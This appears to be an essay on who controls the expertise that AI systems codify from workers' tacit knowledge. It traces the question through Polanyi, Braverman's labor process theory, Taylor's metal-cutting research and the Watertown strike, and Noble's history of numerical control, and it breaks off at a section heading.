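# Who controls the expertise that AI systems codify from workers' tacit knowledge

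## Tacit knowledge and the theory of who controls work

Skilled workers know a good deal that nobody has written down, and their employers have long wanted it in writing. For more than a century, engineers and managers have turned this know-how into instruction cards, manuals, machine settings, software and, most recently, AI systems. Developers build these systems from recorded calls, production logs, interviews and graded examples, and the firm can keep using them after the workers who supplied the know-how have left. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) calls this process "expertise capture" and defines it as the absorption of workers' applied judgment into AI resources that an organization controls.

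Training a professional brewer usually takes ten years or more, and skilled workers at the Japanese brewer Kirin used to draw up production plans from their own experience. Kirin and the Mitsubishi Research Institute then interviewed skilled workers at each factory and developed an AI system that incorporates their knowledge. Managers now use it to review past production records and decide the combination of ingredients and the fermentation times. Mikamoto (2026) retells the case in *Real Subsumption and AI*, drawing on a 2017 newspaper report.

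Kirin's brewers still have the knowledge they shared in those interviews, but other people can now use it without asking them. To see how much that matters, it helps to ask who holds the record of the know-how, who sets the standard for judging work good or bad, who may change that standard, and who could still make the beer if the system failed. At Kirin, the company holds the record, and managers seem to have taken over much of the standard, since they now pick the combination that counts as best. Mikamoto does not report who may overrule the system, or whether Kirin still trains brewers for a decade. The same questions apply wherever a firm codifies what its workers know. Different people can hold each kind of control, so a worker can keep a skill in full but lose all say over what counts as good work.

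### What a skilled person cannot say

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with a cyclist who stays upright with no idea, or quite the wrong idea, of how. Polanyi argues that people know things in two ways at once, attending to some things by relying on others. A batsman, for example, attends to the ball by relying on his feel for the bat, and he loses the stroke if he looks at the bat. The knowledge he relies on is tacit, and it is hard to inspect because attending to the parts of a performance disrupts the whole.

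Polanyi grants that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that this may help in training. But a learner who has mastered each act separately must still find the knack of coordinating them. People can also teach a skill without being able to state all of it. Their instructions work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow them, and through that effort the pupil discovers something the teacher could not say.

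Judgment works the same way. Lists of symptoms are useless to medical students until they have practiced at the bedside. In Polanyi's day, British police reconstructed a suspect's face by having a witness pick the closest matches from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. The composite was only one clue among others, even though the witness might recognize the suspect at a glance.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had approached this gap differently in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further rule about when to apply the rules wouldn't help, because he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concludes that knowing how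 to do something cannot consist in knowing a stock of truths, however large. Rules are drawn from practice afterwards, as when logicians extracted their formulas from reasoning that people could already do.

Philosophers still dispute how far this regress reaches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, it bears on the claim that intelligent action needs a separate inner act of considering propositions, but it cannot be recast as an argument against the later view that a mental state of grasping propositions is what makes action intelligent. The dispute matters little to anyone writing a manual, because even if an expert's skill is ultimately a grasp of truths, reciting those truths to a novice does not make the novice an expert.

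In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) distinguishes three things that the term "tacit knowledge" covers. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone put in the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do but the person cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do, and individuals draw on it.

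Relational knowledge is tacit for ordinary reasons. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers, mentions people who keep secrets and people who don't realize that a newcomer needs to be told something. His first study followed scientists who were learning to build a new kind of laser, and much of what they lacked was relational knowledge. A patient interviewer can draw it out gradually. Collective knowledge is harder to get at. Collins argues that machines can do much of what a master baker does but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that criterion belongs to a community. He doesn't claim this will always be true, only that nobody can foresee how to make such knowledge explicit. The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to a learner, so a firm that interviews its experts may collect only the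 relational part and believe it has everything.

### How examples can carry what rules cannot

Codification means turning know-how into a form that other people or machines can store and use. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), which examines how knowledge workers share their expertise with AI systems, describes codification as a central strategy organizations use to preserve what workers know. Citing earlier research, it cautions that successful reuse depends on who produced the knowledge, who uses it, and how their work contexts relate.

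*How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, published in January 2026, describes a software framework for codifying two kinds of expert knowledge. If-then logic, such as checking whether a calculation had converged, went directly into code. A visualization expert's sense of how to draw a chart, such as using dashed lines for variables that had not converged, depended on context and could not be reduced to simple rules, so developers had to put it into the AI model's instructions or into material the model could look up. One stated aim was to maintain expert-level quality without an expert overseeing the output. A firm that achieves this has less reason to keep people who can do the work without the system.

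Both of those methods need an expert who can explain at least part of the skill, but machine learning can work from examples alone. Polanyi describes experiments in which people learned in a similar way. Psychologists briefly showed them nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, yet when questioned they named the wrong ones. They had learned the distinction without being able to state it. To train a model, developers supply many cases, each paired with what the skilled person did or decided, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to that person's. Nobody has to say which features the person went by, so developers can use recordings of the person's work even when an interview would fail.

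Examples contain only what was recorded. A bakery's log may include oven temperatures and nothing about how the dough felt. Examples also contain the verdicts of whoever judged the cases. Language is Collins's own example of collective knowledge, yet language models have learned a great deal of it from text, although no one ever made its rules fully explicit. A machine can evidently acquire much of a community's practice without anyone explaining it, but it acquires the practice as it stood in the records. Bakers and their customers keep revising what they will accept, and someone has to decide whether to update the model to match.

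### Braverman's argument

Labor process theory studies who controls how people work. Its modern form began in 1974 with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* by Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith and pipefitter. The book starts from Karl Marx's comparison of a bee with an architect, who has the building in mind before it stands. Human beings can separate the plan from the labor, so that one person conceives the work and another carries it out, whereas a spider cannot hand the weaving of its web to another spider because its plan and its movements are one instinct.

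Employers buy workers' time, the power to labor over an agreed period, because they cannot buy a person's ability to work and take it away. How much work they get from that time depends on the worker's state of mind and history, on workplace conditions and on supervision, so they cannot calculate it in advance as they can a machine's contribution to each unit of product. Employers and workers also want different things from that time.

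Early employers tried to escape the difficulty by buying finished work. They sent materials out to households at piece rates, or contracted with skilled men who hired their own helpers. This fixed the cost of each unit, but it let the workers decide how to do the work, and employers could not reorganize a process that they did not direct. So they gathered workers under one roof, set the hours and watched for idleness. Even then, workers kept control of the job itself when only they knew how to do it, because employers could not tell how fast it could be done.

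Braverman finds the answer to that problem in scientific management, the engineer Frederick Taylor's method, in which managers study each task, fix one best way to do it and prescribe it. He reduces the method to three principles. First, managers gather the knowledge that workers have built up and turn it into rules and formulas, so that production no longer depends on the workers' skill. Second, they move all possible planning out of the shop and into their own department, which Braverman calls the separation of conception from execution. Third, they use their monopoly of knowledge to specify every task in advance, including the method and the time allowed. The monopoly is essential to the argument, because if managers merely learned what workers knew, both sides would have the knowledge. Power shifts when workers lose that knowledge or no longer have any use for it.

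Taylor conceded that many workers had the intelligence to study their own work. But he argued that they had neither the time nor the money for experiments, and that a worker who found a quicker method would have an interest in keeping it to himself. Braverman emphasizes the point about money. On Taylor's reasoning, he says, the knowledge belongs to management for the same reason the factory does, because only management can pay for it. Braverman adds that management also wants to cut labor costs, since a firm that has split a job can run most of the machines with people who have less training and accept lower pay.

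An employer could apply Taylor's argument to a trained AI model almost unchanged, since the firm pays for the recording, the computing and the working hours. *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, however, treats the resulting resource as jointly produced. The workers' expertise is entangled with company data, obligations to clients and employer-funded work, so neither side can cleanly separate its share.

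### The critics and the replies

Many readers found Braverman's workers too passive. The sociologist Paul Thompson reported the charge that Braverman had deliberately left out class struggle and consciousness, and so missed how resistance affects technology. Mikamoto replies that resistance is there from the start, because Braverman counts workers' state of mind among the things that make the output of an hour of labor uncertain, and because managers would have nothing to overcome if nobody resisted. This is fair, but only up to a point, since Braverman mostly uses resistance to explain why managers want control, and much less often to explain what they end up with. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026), a review of research on computing and work, cites London bus drivers who chose not to activate the performance monitors on their buses and drove just well enough to keep expectations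 low. A firm that trained a model on their driving would have learned a lower standard than the drivers could meet.

Andrew Friedman objected that Braverman had mistaken one management strategy for management as a whole. That strategy was Taylor's direct control, which relies on close supervision and gives workers little discretion. Employers who run into its limits often turn to what Friedman called responsible autonomy, giving workers some leeway and trying to channel their initiative toward the firm's goals. Mikamoto answers that Braverman's account is mainly about the transfer of knowledge, not stopwatches and close supervision. If so, the two views are easier to combine than either side allowed. An AI assistant, for example, can leave workers free to ignore its suggestions while the firm records what they do instead and uses those examples to train the next version.

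In Richard Edwards's account, any system of control has to direct work, evaluate it and discipline workers who fall short. In small firms, the boss does this in person, through threats and favors. Technical control builds the direction into machinery, such as an assembly line that sets the pace of work. Bureaucratic control relies on written rules, job grades and the promise of a career. Edwards's account refines Braverman's more than it refutes it, and it is useful for analyzing AI because one product can combine several kinds of control. For example, call-center software can exert technical control by suggesting an agent's next sentence and bureaucratic control through the scoring policy behind the agent's review.

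Michael Burawoy asked instead why workers put in as much effort as they do. In the machine shop he studied, workers made a game of beating the piece-rate quota, which they called "making out." They played for the bonus, the recognition and the satisfaction of playing well, without anyone having to drive them. Burawoy concluded that management secures consent as well as obedience, and that workers who seem to act on their own account help to maintain the arrangement they work under. Qin and Cheon note that later critics thought he assumed too much about a human need for creativity and dignity, and that he neglected gender. These criticisms don't undermine his main point. Experts may hand over their know-how gladly, because it is pleasant to be the person whose judgment the system copies. Even if the brewers at Kirin did not protest, they may still have given up something of value.

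The strongest objection to a simple deskilling thesis is that new technology also creates skill. It can call for new abilities even while it fragments or downgrades existing work, and the effects differ by occupation, experience and how people use the tool. Qin and Cheon accept this and cite research by Holm and Lorenz, who found that AI reduces workers' autonomy at every skill level when employers use it to give orders. John Bellamy Foster has defended Braverman by saying that his real subject was polarization, the worsening of work for the working class rather than for everyone. This defense works, but it makes the theory hard to refute with general statistics about skill, because rising skill in some jobs now counts as compatible with it. It seems better to treat deskilling as a possibility to check in each workplace.

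Others have accused Braverman of nostalgia for craft work. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he answered the charge in his introduction. His argument rests on employers' purchase of workers' time, so it would stand even if craft work had been miserable.

### Deskilling a job and deskilling a person

Critics and defenders often talk past each other because "deskilling" can mean either that an employer has redesigned a job to demand less skill or that a person has lost skill by ceasing to practice. Braverman wrote mainly about the first, and one can happen without the other. A master brewer who now follows a computer's schedule has a deskilled job but, for some time at least, keeps all of the old ability and could take over if the system failed.

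Over time the first kind tends to lead to the second, and not only because people forget skills. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes junior staff in product development who never acquire tacit judgment because AI now generates the ideas, simulates the consumers and drafts the communications, work that would have taught them. The organization may end up with sophisticated users of AI output who cannot tell when the output is wrong, and the gap stays hidden until a novel problem arises. The second, personal kind is the one that matters for human oversight, because people who monitor an AI system, judge its output and stop or correct it need judgment of their own, which a job description can't give them.

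### The theory applied to AI in 2026

Qin and Cheon want designers of workplace technology to take up labor process theory. They reviewed 313 papers on labor from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computing systems and how to design them. They argue that the field's older workplace studies looked closely at how workers coordinate but too little at the relation between workers and owners. They see machine learning, like earlier knowledge-management software, as a further step in a long process by which firms absorb skill into equipment. Their proposals include studying managers as well as workers, examining how systems produce consent among workers, and designing tools that reunite the planning of work with its execution.

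Mikamoto goes further, using Marx's distinction between formal and real subsumption. Under formal subsumption, workers take the employer's orders but still do the work in their own way. Under real subsumption, the employer has remade the work itself and taken over the knowledge it requires. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* dates real subsumption to the rise of large-scale, science-based industry in the late nineteenth century. Mikamoto argues that managers in Taylor's time had to extract this knowledge against resistance, but that AI doesn't need managers to extract it because running the operation produces the data. Besides Kirin, Mikamoto cites Nichirei, Japan's largest frozen-food company, where a Hitachi system now assigns workers to production, a task that experts used to plan from experience. Mikamoto also cites taxis with dashboard cameras, where each trip adds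 to the data used to direct drivers to their next passenger.

The taxi case fits this claim well, but the Kirin case does not, because the company had to interview its brewers, who could have withheld some of what they knew. Mikamoto concedes that employers never complete real subsumption, and expects a new kind of management to emerge to subordinate workers to AI. The article's remedy is also more radical than most. Mikamoto argues that giving workers ownership of the system would not be enough, because employers have shaped the knowledge inside it for profit, so the knowledge itself has to change. Mikamoto does not say what a brewery's knowledge would look like after such a change.

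*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a different explanation for why experts cooperate, based on economics. It models the growth of knowledge as the sum of two terms, one for research and one for "tacit extraction." The second is βT_nm, where T_nm is the expert work that firms mine and β is the capture rate, the efficiency with which digital systems record what people do. A higher β makes the stock of knowledge grow faster without new research, so firms have a reason to log more. Experts can see that their intuition will lose value once software contains it, but they sell it anyway because what they know is rarely unique to them, and if one refuses, a competitor will take the money. The paper calls this the Codifier's Curse. The curse depends on experts bargaining individually, whereas the machinists whom Taylor fought as a young gang boss held out together for nearly three years,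 and the laborers he trained to replace them at first joined them.

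## Taylor's metal-cutting research and the Watertown Arsenal strike

Taylor (1911), in *The Principles of Scientific Management*, traces his method to the machine shop of the Midvale Steel Company, where the machinists could resist him because nobody in management knew how fast a lathe could cut steel. They had agreed on a pace for every machine, about a third of a good day's work by Taylor's estimate, and made newcomers keep to it. When friends among them asked whether they should speed up, he admitted that in their place he would refuse too, because the company would cut the piece rate and they would work harder for the same money. As foreman, he estimated that the men under him together had ten times his knowledge and skill, and he set out to close the gap with experiments paid for by the company.

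### Twenty-six years of cutting steel

A lathe turns a piece of metal against a tool, which peels off a shaving. For every cut, the machinist must choose a cutting speed (how fast the metal moves past the tool) and a feed (how far the tool advances with each turn). The feed determines how thick the shaving is. Cutting faster saves time, but cutting too fast ruins the tool.

In the fall of 1880 Midvale's president, William Sellers, let Taylor begin studying these choices by cutting locomotive tires of hard, uniform steel on a boring mill, a related machine. Taylor expected to finish in six months, but the work went on, with interruptions, for about 26 years. He and his colleagues used ten machines, recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments, cut more than 800,000 pounds of metal into chips and spent an estimated $150,000 to $200,000. They found twelve variables that affect the answer,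 and the hardest part of each experiment was holding eleven steady while changing the twelfth.

The variables differ greatly in how much they affect cutting speed. A lathe can cut very soft steel 100 times as fast as semi-hardened steel, and the best high-speed tools can run seven times as fast as tempered carbon steel tools. A good stream of water on the tool adds about 41 percent to the speed, while the angles of the cutting edge change it by only about 2 percent. The other variables include the shape of the tool, the thickness of the shaving, the depth of the cut, how long the tool must last between grindings, chatter, the diameter of the piece, the pressure of the chip on the tool, and the power and gearing of the machine.

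Taylor (1906), in *On the art of cutting metals*, presented the results to an engineers' meeting in New York. Machinists could not have told him everything the experiments showed. For example, makers of self-hardening tools had warned customers never to use water on them, but the experimenters found that water let those tools cut about a third faster. The experimenters took their questions from the machinists' trade and found many of the answers themselves. This complicates the idea that Taylor simply took what machinists knew, although he did describe management's task as "gathering together all of the traditional knowledge" of the workmen. The company could eventually make the machinist's decisions without asking him.

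To use the results, Taylor's group had to turn them into formulas. One is V = 90/T^(1/8), where V is the cutting speed and T is how many minutes the tool must last before regrinding. *Lesson 5 of Process Industrial Engineering ONLINE Course (Module)* (2020), which reprints part of the 1906 paper, gives another, in which speed varies roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the feed. Solving the formulas took far too long for a working shop. A good mathematician needed two to six hours for a single problem, longer than most of the jobs took, and the mathematicians Taylor consulted thought trial and error was the only way to solve a problem with twelve variables.

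Taylor's colleague Carl Barth solved this problem with a special slide rule, developed at the Bethlehem Steel Company. A slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths on logarithmic scales, which suits laws that consist mostly of multiplied factors. The same general formula held for hard and soft metals, with only the constants changed, so one slide rule could serve for all of them. With it, any good mechanic could find the answer in less than half a minute, whether or not he understood the mathematics.

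### One cut, before and after

Suppose a machinist has to cut a half-inch layer of metal off a steel shaft, either in one pass or in four passes of an eighth of an inch each. By Taylor's figures, the shallower cut can run 1.36 times as fast, so at the same feed the four passes take almost three times as long as the single pass.

The feed involves a similar choice. If the machinist doubles it, he must slow the lathe by a factor of about 1.4, but each turn removes twice as much metal, so he still finishes about 1.4 times as fast. But the pressure on the tool rises by a factor of about 1.7, according to another of Taylor's formulas. A weak lathe may not be able to pull the cut, and a slender shaft may chatter. The machinist also has to decide how hard to use the tool. If he regrinds it every 20 minutes instead of every hour and a half, he can run about 20 percent faster, but he has to stop more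 than four times as often.

Before Taylor's system, a machinist settled all this from experience, and in many shops he was also responsible for his tools. He had learned mostly by watching the men around him. Under the new system, a planner worked out the job at least a day ahead and gave the machinist written instructions, which for this shaft would fix the tool, depth, speed, feed and exact time allowed. The machinist mounted the shaft and carried out the plan. He earned a bonus if he did the job correctly within the time. The planner could not know about a hard spot in that particular shaft, so the machinist still had to notice it.

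Shops could have given each machinist a slide rule and left these decisions to him. Taylor reports that machinists who knew no mathematics used such rules every day for years. He gave practical reasons for a separate planning room. The records of an ordinary machine shop filled thousands of pages, and a man could not work at his machine and at a desk at the same time. He added that planning and doing usually call for different types of men. The practical reasons show that somebody had to spend time at the desk, but they do not show that machinists couldn't take turns there or vote on what the planners decided. The separation of conception from execution, as Braverman called it, was therefore partly a choice about organization, even where the science was sound.

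Taylor's most striking evidence for the science comes from a company of about 300 men that had built the same machine for ten to fifteen years. The superintendent chose a typical machine tool, which a first-class mechanic had run for ten or twelve years. Taylor's team recorded the mechanic's times, then did similar pieces two and a half to nine times as fast. Better steel does not explain the result, because they used the high-speed steel the shop already had. But they had also changed the pulleys and reshaped the tools, and Taylor concedes that many such changes were beyond a machinist's control even if he knew what was needed. The trial therefore mostly compared two ways of running a shop, rather than two people's judgment. A mechanic with authority to alter his own machine might have closed part of the gap.

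### What the stopwatch added

The cutting laws applied only while the tool was cutting. For the handwork of lifting, clamping and measuring, Taylor relied on time study. An observer with a stopwatch divided a job into small motions, timed each one and looked for the quickest way to do it. Taylor thought that workmen in any trade used perhaps forty to a hundred different ways of doing each thing, because they had learned from their neighbors, and that one of these was always the best. Through time study, the company did collect its workers' know-how, since the observer began with the methods they already used.

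Taylor's earlier work *Shop Management* repeats a definition of management as deciding exactly what workers should do and then making sure they do it well and cheaply. Managers used a stopwatch to put a figure on what they wanted. At the Watertown Arsenal, an army factory in Massachusetts, they took the time a job required and added two-thirds, so a 30-minute job was allowed 50 minutes. Workers received half a minute's extra pay for every minute they saved. A man who finished in 30 minutes saved 20 and was paid for 40, a third more than his usual rate, while a man who used the full allowance still got his ordinary day's pay. An observer could measure the 30 minutes, but management chose the size of the allowance and the bonus rate, which no metal-cutting experiment could have determined.

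### The strike at Watertown

According to the Swedish essay *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020), Taylor had found sympathizers among army officers, who dealt with industrial problems as much as military ones, and they had tried his methods in some arsenals with little resistance from workers. William Crozier, the general in charge of ordnance, brought Barth to Watertown in June 1909. Barth spent about two years studying the machinery and reorganizing the plant before the arsenal offered its first bonus in May 1911.

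Unger (2005) argues in *Aitken Response* that the engineering department could not have dealt with the workers without the paperwork of those two years. Job cards, bills of materials and route sheets tracked each piece of metal through the shop. This change drew less protest than the bonus.

The protest came from the foundry, where molders shape sand into molds for molten metal. In the summer of 1911 managers tried to extend the bonus system to them. Aitken, in *Scientific Management in Action*, dates the walkout from a foundry worker's refusal to work against a stopwatch. The entire foundry force left and returned a few days later. Crozier suspected that a union campaign had encouraged them, because the American Federation of Labor and the machinists' union had attacked plans for the same system at the Rock Island Arsenal that spring. Unger suggests that the molders may have objected to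 Dwight Merrick, the time-study man, as much as to being timed, because he was neither an officer nor an expert molder who had risen to foreman. Both explanations could be true. If Unger is right, the molders cared about who was entitled to judge their work, and a larger bonus would not have met their objection.

On August 21 the House of Representatives set up a special committee, which held hearings in Boston, New York and Washington from October 1911 to February 1912. The system stayed in place meanwhile. Crozier reported that on about sixty jobs the arsenal's workers produced roughly two and a half times as much as they had under day work, and that machinists on bonus jobs earned an average of 24 percent above their day rate. He said nobody had lost a job for failing to earn a bonus. Even so, in June 1913 a majority of the employees petitioned for an end to the stopwatch system, and their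 union representatives then submitted their own petition.

In March 1915, the House pushed an unwilling Senate into accepting clauses in the army and navy spending bills that barred using the money for stopwatch time studies or bonus payments. The ban took effect that July. It dealt with the parts of the system that workers could see and feel, but did not require the arsenal to return planning to the machinists or discard the slide rules.

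### The union case and the Hoxie investigation

John Frey of the Molders' Union made the deeper objection in the *American Federationist* in May 1916. He distinguished two ways in which craft knowledge was being separated from craft skill. In the first, machinery and standardized products narrowed a worker's trade but left him a craftsman of a limited kind. In the second, which Frey thought more dangerous, employers gathered the scattered knowledge of a craft, organized it, kept it to themselves, and gave back to each worker only the detailed instructions he needed for one small task. Taylor described the process in much the same way, but the two men disagreed about whether it left the worker better off.

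The economist Robert Hoxie investigated the question in 1915 for the US Commission on Industrial Relations. The Stevens Archives hold his questionnaire, along with two typescripts, one setting out the unions' objections and the other scientific managers' claims about labor. Hoxie published his findings in *Scientific Management and Labor*, often called the Hoxie Report, although the book gives his own views and was not the commission's official report. *Efficiency Methods*, a British book of the period, describes it as mostly "very searching criticism".

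Hoxie (1916), in *Why Organized Labor Opposes Scientific Management*, examined the usual explanations for the unions' hostility and concluded that a more basic reason was that craft unions depend on fixed and uniform conditions, while scientific management aims at constant change. He judged the two principles incompatible. A union can negotiate a rate for a job only if the job stays the same for long enough. If managers can retime it, divide it or change the tools whenever they learn something, the agreement soon covers a job that no longer exists. Hoxie's argument also counts against the unions, because rules that keep a job fixed can keep out a better method.

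The commission could not agree on its findings. In *Report of Commissioners John R. Commons and Florence J. Harriman*, the two commissioners declined to accept any of the staff's findings because employers, employees and others affected had not had the chance to criticize them. For labor law, they proposed a council of employers and union representatives, a body with no equivalent in Taylor's planning room. The council would see every draft rule in advance and could publish objections but not veto it.

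### Taylor's defense

Taylor thought that workers gained from leaving the planning to managers. He argued that managers could teach everyone the best method, where previously each man had to solve every problem alone, and that workers under his system earned 30 to 100 percent more than similar men nearby. He also claimed that measurement protected workers from their foremen. At a bicycle-ball factory he reorganized, clerks kept a daily record of the quantity and quality of each inspector's work, partly to guard against the foreman's prejudices. The foreman also mixed a known number of defective balls into test lots to catch careless inspection.

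The claim about foremen has some merit, since a worker can dispute a written record more easily than a boss's opinion. But the inspectors had no part in choosing the measure, and they had little say over their hours. When Taylor let them vote on a shorter day at the same pay, they rejected it unanimously, but he shortened the day anyway a few months later. Their output rose with each cut, which showed that he was right about the hours.

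By Taylor's own figures, workers shared unevenly in the gains. In the ball factory, 35 inspectors did the work of 120, with better accuracy and 80 to 100 percent higher pay. Total wages for inspection therefore fell by more than 40 percent, and Taylor acknowledges that he laid off many of the most intelligent and trustworthy women because their perception was too slow. In the 300-man machine shop, output per man more than doubled, while daily earnings rose by about 35 percent. Taylor answered fears about job losses by arguing that cheaper goods increase demand, as had happened with shoes. That may hold for an industry over many years, but it did not help the inspectors he laid off.

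Better support came from a New Jersey cotton mill that Taylor's associate Henry Gantt had reorganized. Wages rose by about 30 percent in many departments, and output by perhaps 20 to 30 percent. Edith Wyatt, who had long worked for a consumers' league that campaigned for better conditions for women workers, investigated the mill and told the House committee that almost all the women she spoke to were pleased with the system. She blamed it for strain in a few tasks, such as stamping on pedals, but judged that conditions had improved overall. She also thought that everyone, including the engineers, would have benefited if the workers had been organized and able to state their own grievances. The number of employees had fallen noticeably when Gantt first set tasks, so those who disliked the system most may already have left.

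### How far firms followed Taylor

Taylor wrote in 1911 that at least 50,000 American workmen were employed under his system. Three years later he raised the figure to between 150,000 and 200,000, but told the Commission on Industrial Relations that all such estimates were pure guesses. C. Bertrand Thompson, who spent parts of three years visiting plants, knew of 140 applications of the system, 120 of them in factories with about 43,000 workers. His counts include firms that had only begun to adopt it.

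Nelson (1974), in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, studied what the engineers installed and found that it only superficially resembled the system Taylor described. Nelson thought it mainly addressed problems of factory coordination, rather than the labor problem its promoters had said it would partly solve. Watertown's route sheets fit that reading well. *A Mental Revolution*, a collection of essays on what became of Taylor's ideas, adds that many employers adopted time study without the rest of the system, and that this did much to turn unions against it. A firm that timed its workers but did no research could push them to work faster while learning little about their craft. Taylor's books are therefore better evidence of what he wanted managers to do than of what most of them did.

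His stories need similar care. The most famous is about a laborer at Bethlehem he calls Schmidt, who went from loading twelve and a half tons of pig iron a day to forty-seven and a half when his pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. Taylor says their conversation went "somewhat" as he reports it. He uses Schmidt to show that a man suited to such work is too "mentally sluggish" to understand its science, yet he also says Schmidt had bought land on his wages and was building a house on it before and after work. Elsewhere he lists two paid days of rest a month among the benefits given to the ball inspectors, then says he is not quite certain they got them. He also boasted that no one working under his system had ever gone on strike. The Watertown molders walked out in the year the book appeared, but they struck to keep the system out of their foundry, so they did not strictly contradict him. Still,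 employers could learn little from his claim about what to expect when they brought the system in.

### Who controlled the machinist's judgment

Taylor published the general laws of metal cutting, so no employer had exclusive possession of them. The planning room kept the shop-specific records of each machine's capacities, the times for each job and the instructions based on them. Managers also set the standard, deciding which method was best, how much time to add to the stopwatch reading and how to divide the saving.

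They could also change it whenever they learned more or wanted more. Taylor promised that they would do so fairly, but workers had no formal way to enforce that promise. The Watertown workers had to go outside the plant, and it took them almost four years from the strike to get two practices banned.

The machinists of 1911 had learned their trade before the planners arrived, so they could still have run their lathes without the instruction cards, though more slowly if Taylor's figures are right. It was less certain that later workers could do the same. Taylor's shops promoted men from simpler jobs and taught them to follow instructions, and men who were always given the right speed and feed had little occasion to learn how to choose them.

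## Two ways to automate a machine tool

Taylor's planners could write a machinist's speeds and feeds on a card, but somebody still had to move the tool. After the Second World War, engineers in the United States developed two ways to control a machine tool from a tape. In record-playback, a machinist made a part once while equipment recorded the machine's motions, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer worked out the motions from a drawing and put them on the tape as numbers. Numerical control became the industry standard. The historian David Noble argues in *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984) that this happened partly because it moved control of production from the shop floor to management.

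### Making the same part both ways

Suppose a shop needs fifty steel plates, each with one end rounded to a radius of 2 inches. Under record-playback, a machinist reads the drawing, clamps a blank to the milling machine, chooses the tool, speed and feed, and cuts the curve by hand. Instruments convert each movement into an electrical signal, and a recorder stores the signals on magnetic tape. For each of the other forty-nine plates, an operator clamps the blank and starts the tape, and motors repeat the machinist's motions. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated such a system in 1947. It reproduced motions to within a thousandth of an inch. A user could also make the tape by running a stylus along a template.

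The machinist had to know how to cut the plate but did not have to explain how. Peaslee pointed out that the tape captured even the adjustments machinists made without thinking, such as those that compensated for tool wear. The tape would repeat those adjustments on the next plate whether or not the tool had worn in the same way, so somebody still had to check the result.

Under numerical control, a programmer has to turn the cutter's whole path into numbers. The center of the cutter cannot follow the edge of the plate, because the cutter has a width. The center of a 1-inch cutter must travel along an arc with a radius of 2.5 inches, half an inch outside the finished edge. Early systems built a curve from many tiny steps, and the programmer or a computer had to calculate them all. The programmer also chooses the tool, the speed, the feed and the depth of cut, which a machinist would have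 chosen at the machine. An operator then sets up the job, loads the tape and watches the machine.

The programmer therefore needs geometry, some grasp of computing, and enough knowledge of machining to foresee problems at a machine that may be far away. In July 1956, Modern Machine Shop said that a tape made at a planning desk in one city could be sent by telephone to a machine anywhere in the world. By 1968, General Electric was offering metalworking companies in 61 cities a shared computer that programmers could use to turn a drawing into a finished tape (General Electric, 1968).

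Employers could keep and copy either kind of tape, and GE's engineers did not see record-playback as a way to protect machinists. Holmes's boss called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists" that would let firms hire cheaper operators. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut, then a GE publicist, noted that it would save the time needed to train a generation of machinists. The engineers did all the machining for the recordings themselves and did not tell the union about the project. The two methods differed most when a firm had a new part to make, because record-playback required someone who could machine the part and numerical control required someone who could program it.

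### Noble's evidence

GE began the project during a bitter conflict with its workers. In January 1946 some 15,000 members of the electrical workers' union in Schenectady, where machinists led the union, joined a national strike. It lasted about two months and won a raise of 18.5 cents an hour. Workers continued to walk out for years over demands to work faster. Managers had a motive to depend less on machinists, but the motive alone doesn't show what decided their choice of technology.

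Better evidence comes from the people who tried to sell record-playback. Holmes remembered many visitors saying they wanted a system that turned drawings into instructions instead of one that copied an operator. Earl Troup, of GE's applications group, recalled that record-playback left the machinist in control of feeds, speeds, the number of cuts and output. Numerical control gave management that control, he said, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer on the project, said managers liked being able to write down what they wanted without having to argue. Some of these recollections date from about thirty years later, but the engineers agree with one another and had no obvious reason to invent an unflattering motive.

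They also gave Noble more ordinary reasons. The equipment had some 200 electronic tubes, and it introduced errors in both recording and playback. GE ran out of money for improvements. It dealt only with companies that built machine tools, so the small shops that might have wanted record-playback never heard of it.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was developing numerical control for the Air Force. In 1951, Thomas Edwards, the civilian engineer who monitored the project for the Air Force, tried to turn it toward recorded motion. He argued that digital control suited jobs with 100 or fewer commands a minute, whereas MIT's machine needed 15,000, and that a recording needed no high-speed computer. He also proposed an "indicer," a small office version of a milling machine on which people could make recordings without tying up a production machine. But the Air Force had already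 taken over MIT's Whirlwind computer project and put money into the digital approach. Edwards lost the argument and eventually left. The military spent $62 million on development alone, according to lecture notes on Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*.

Edwards's defeat supports Noble's view that powerful institutions, not technical merit alone, determined which machine was chosen. It is much weaker evidence about the control of workers, because MIT wanted uses for digital computers and the Air Force wanted to protect an investment. Noble acknowledges that vital Air Force records no longer existed when he began his research.

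### The case for numerical control

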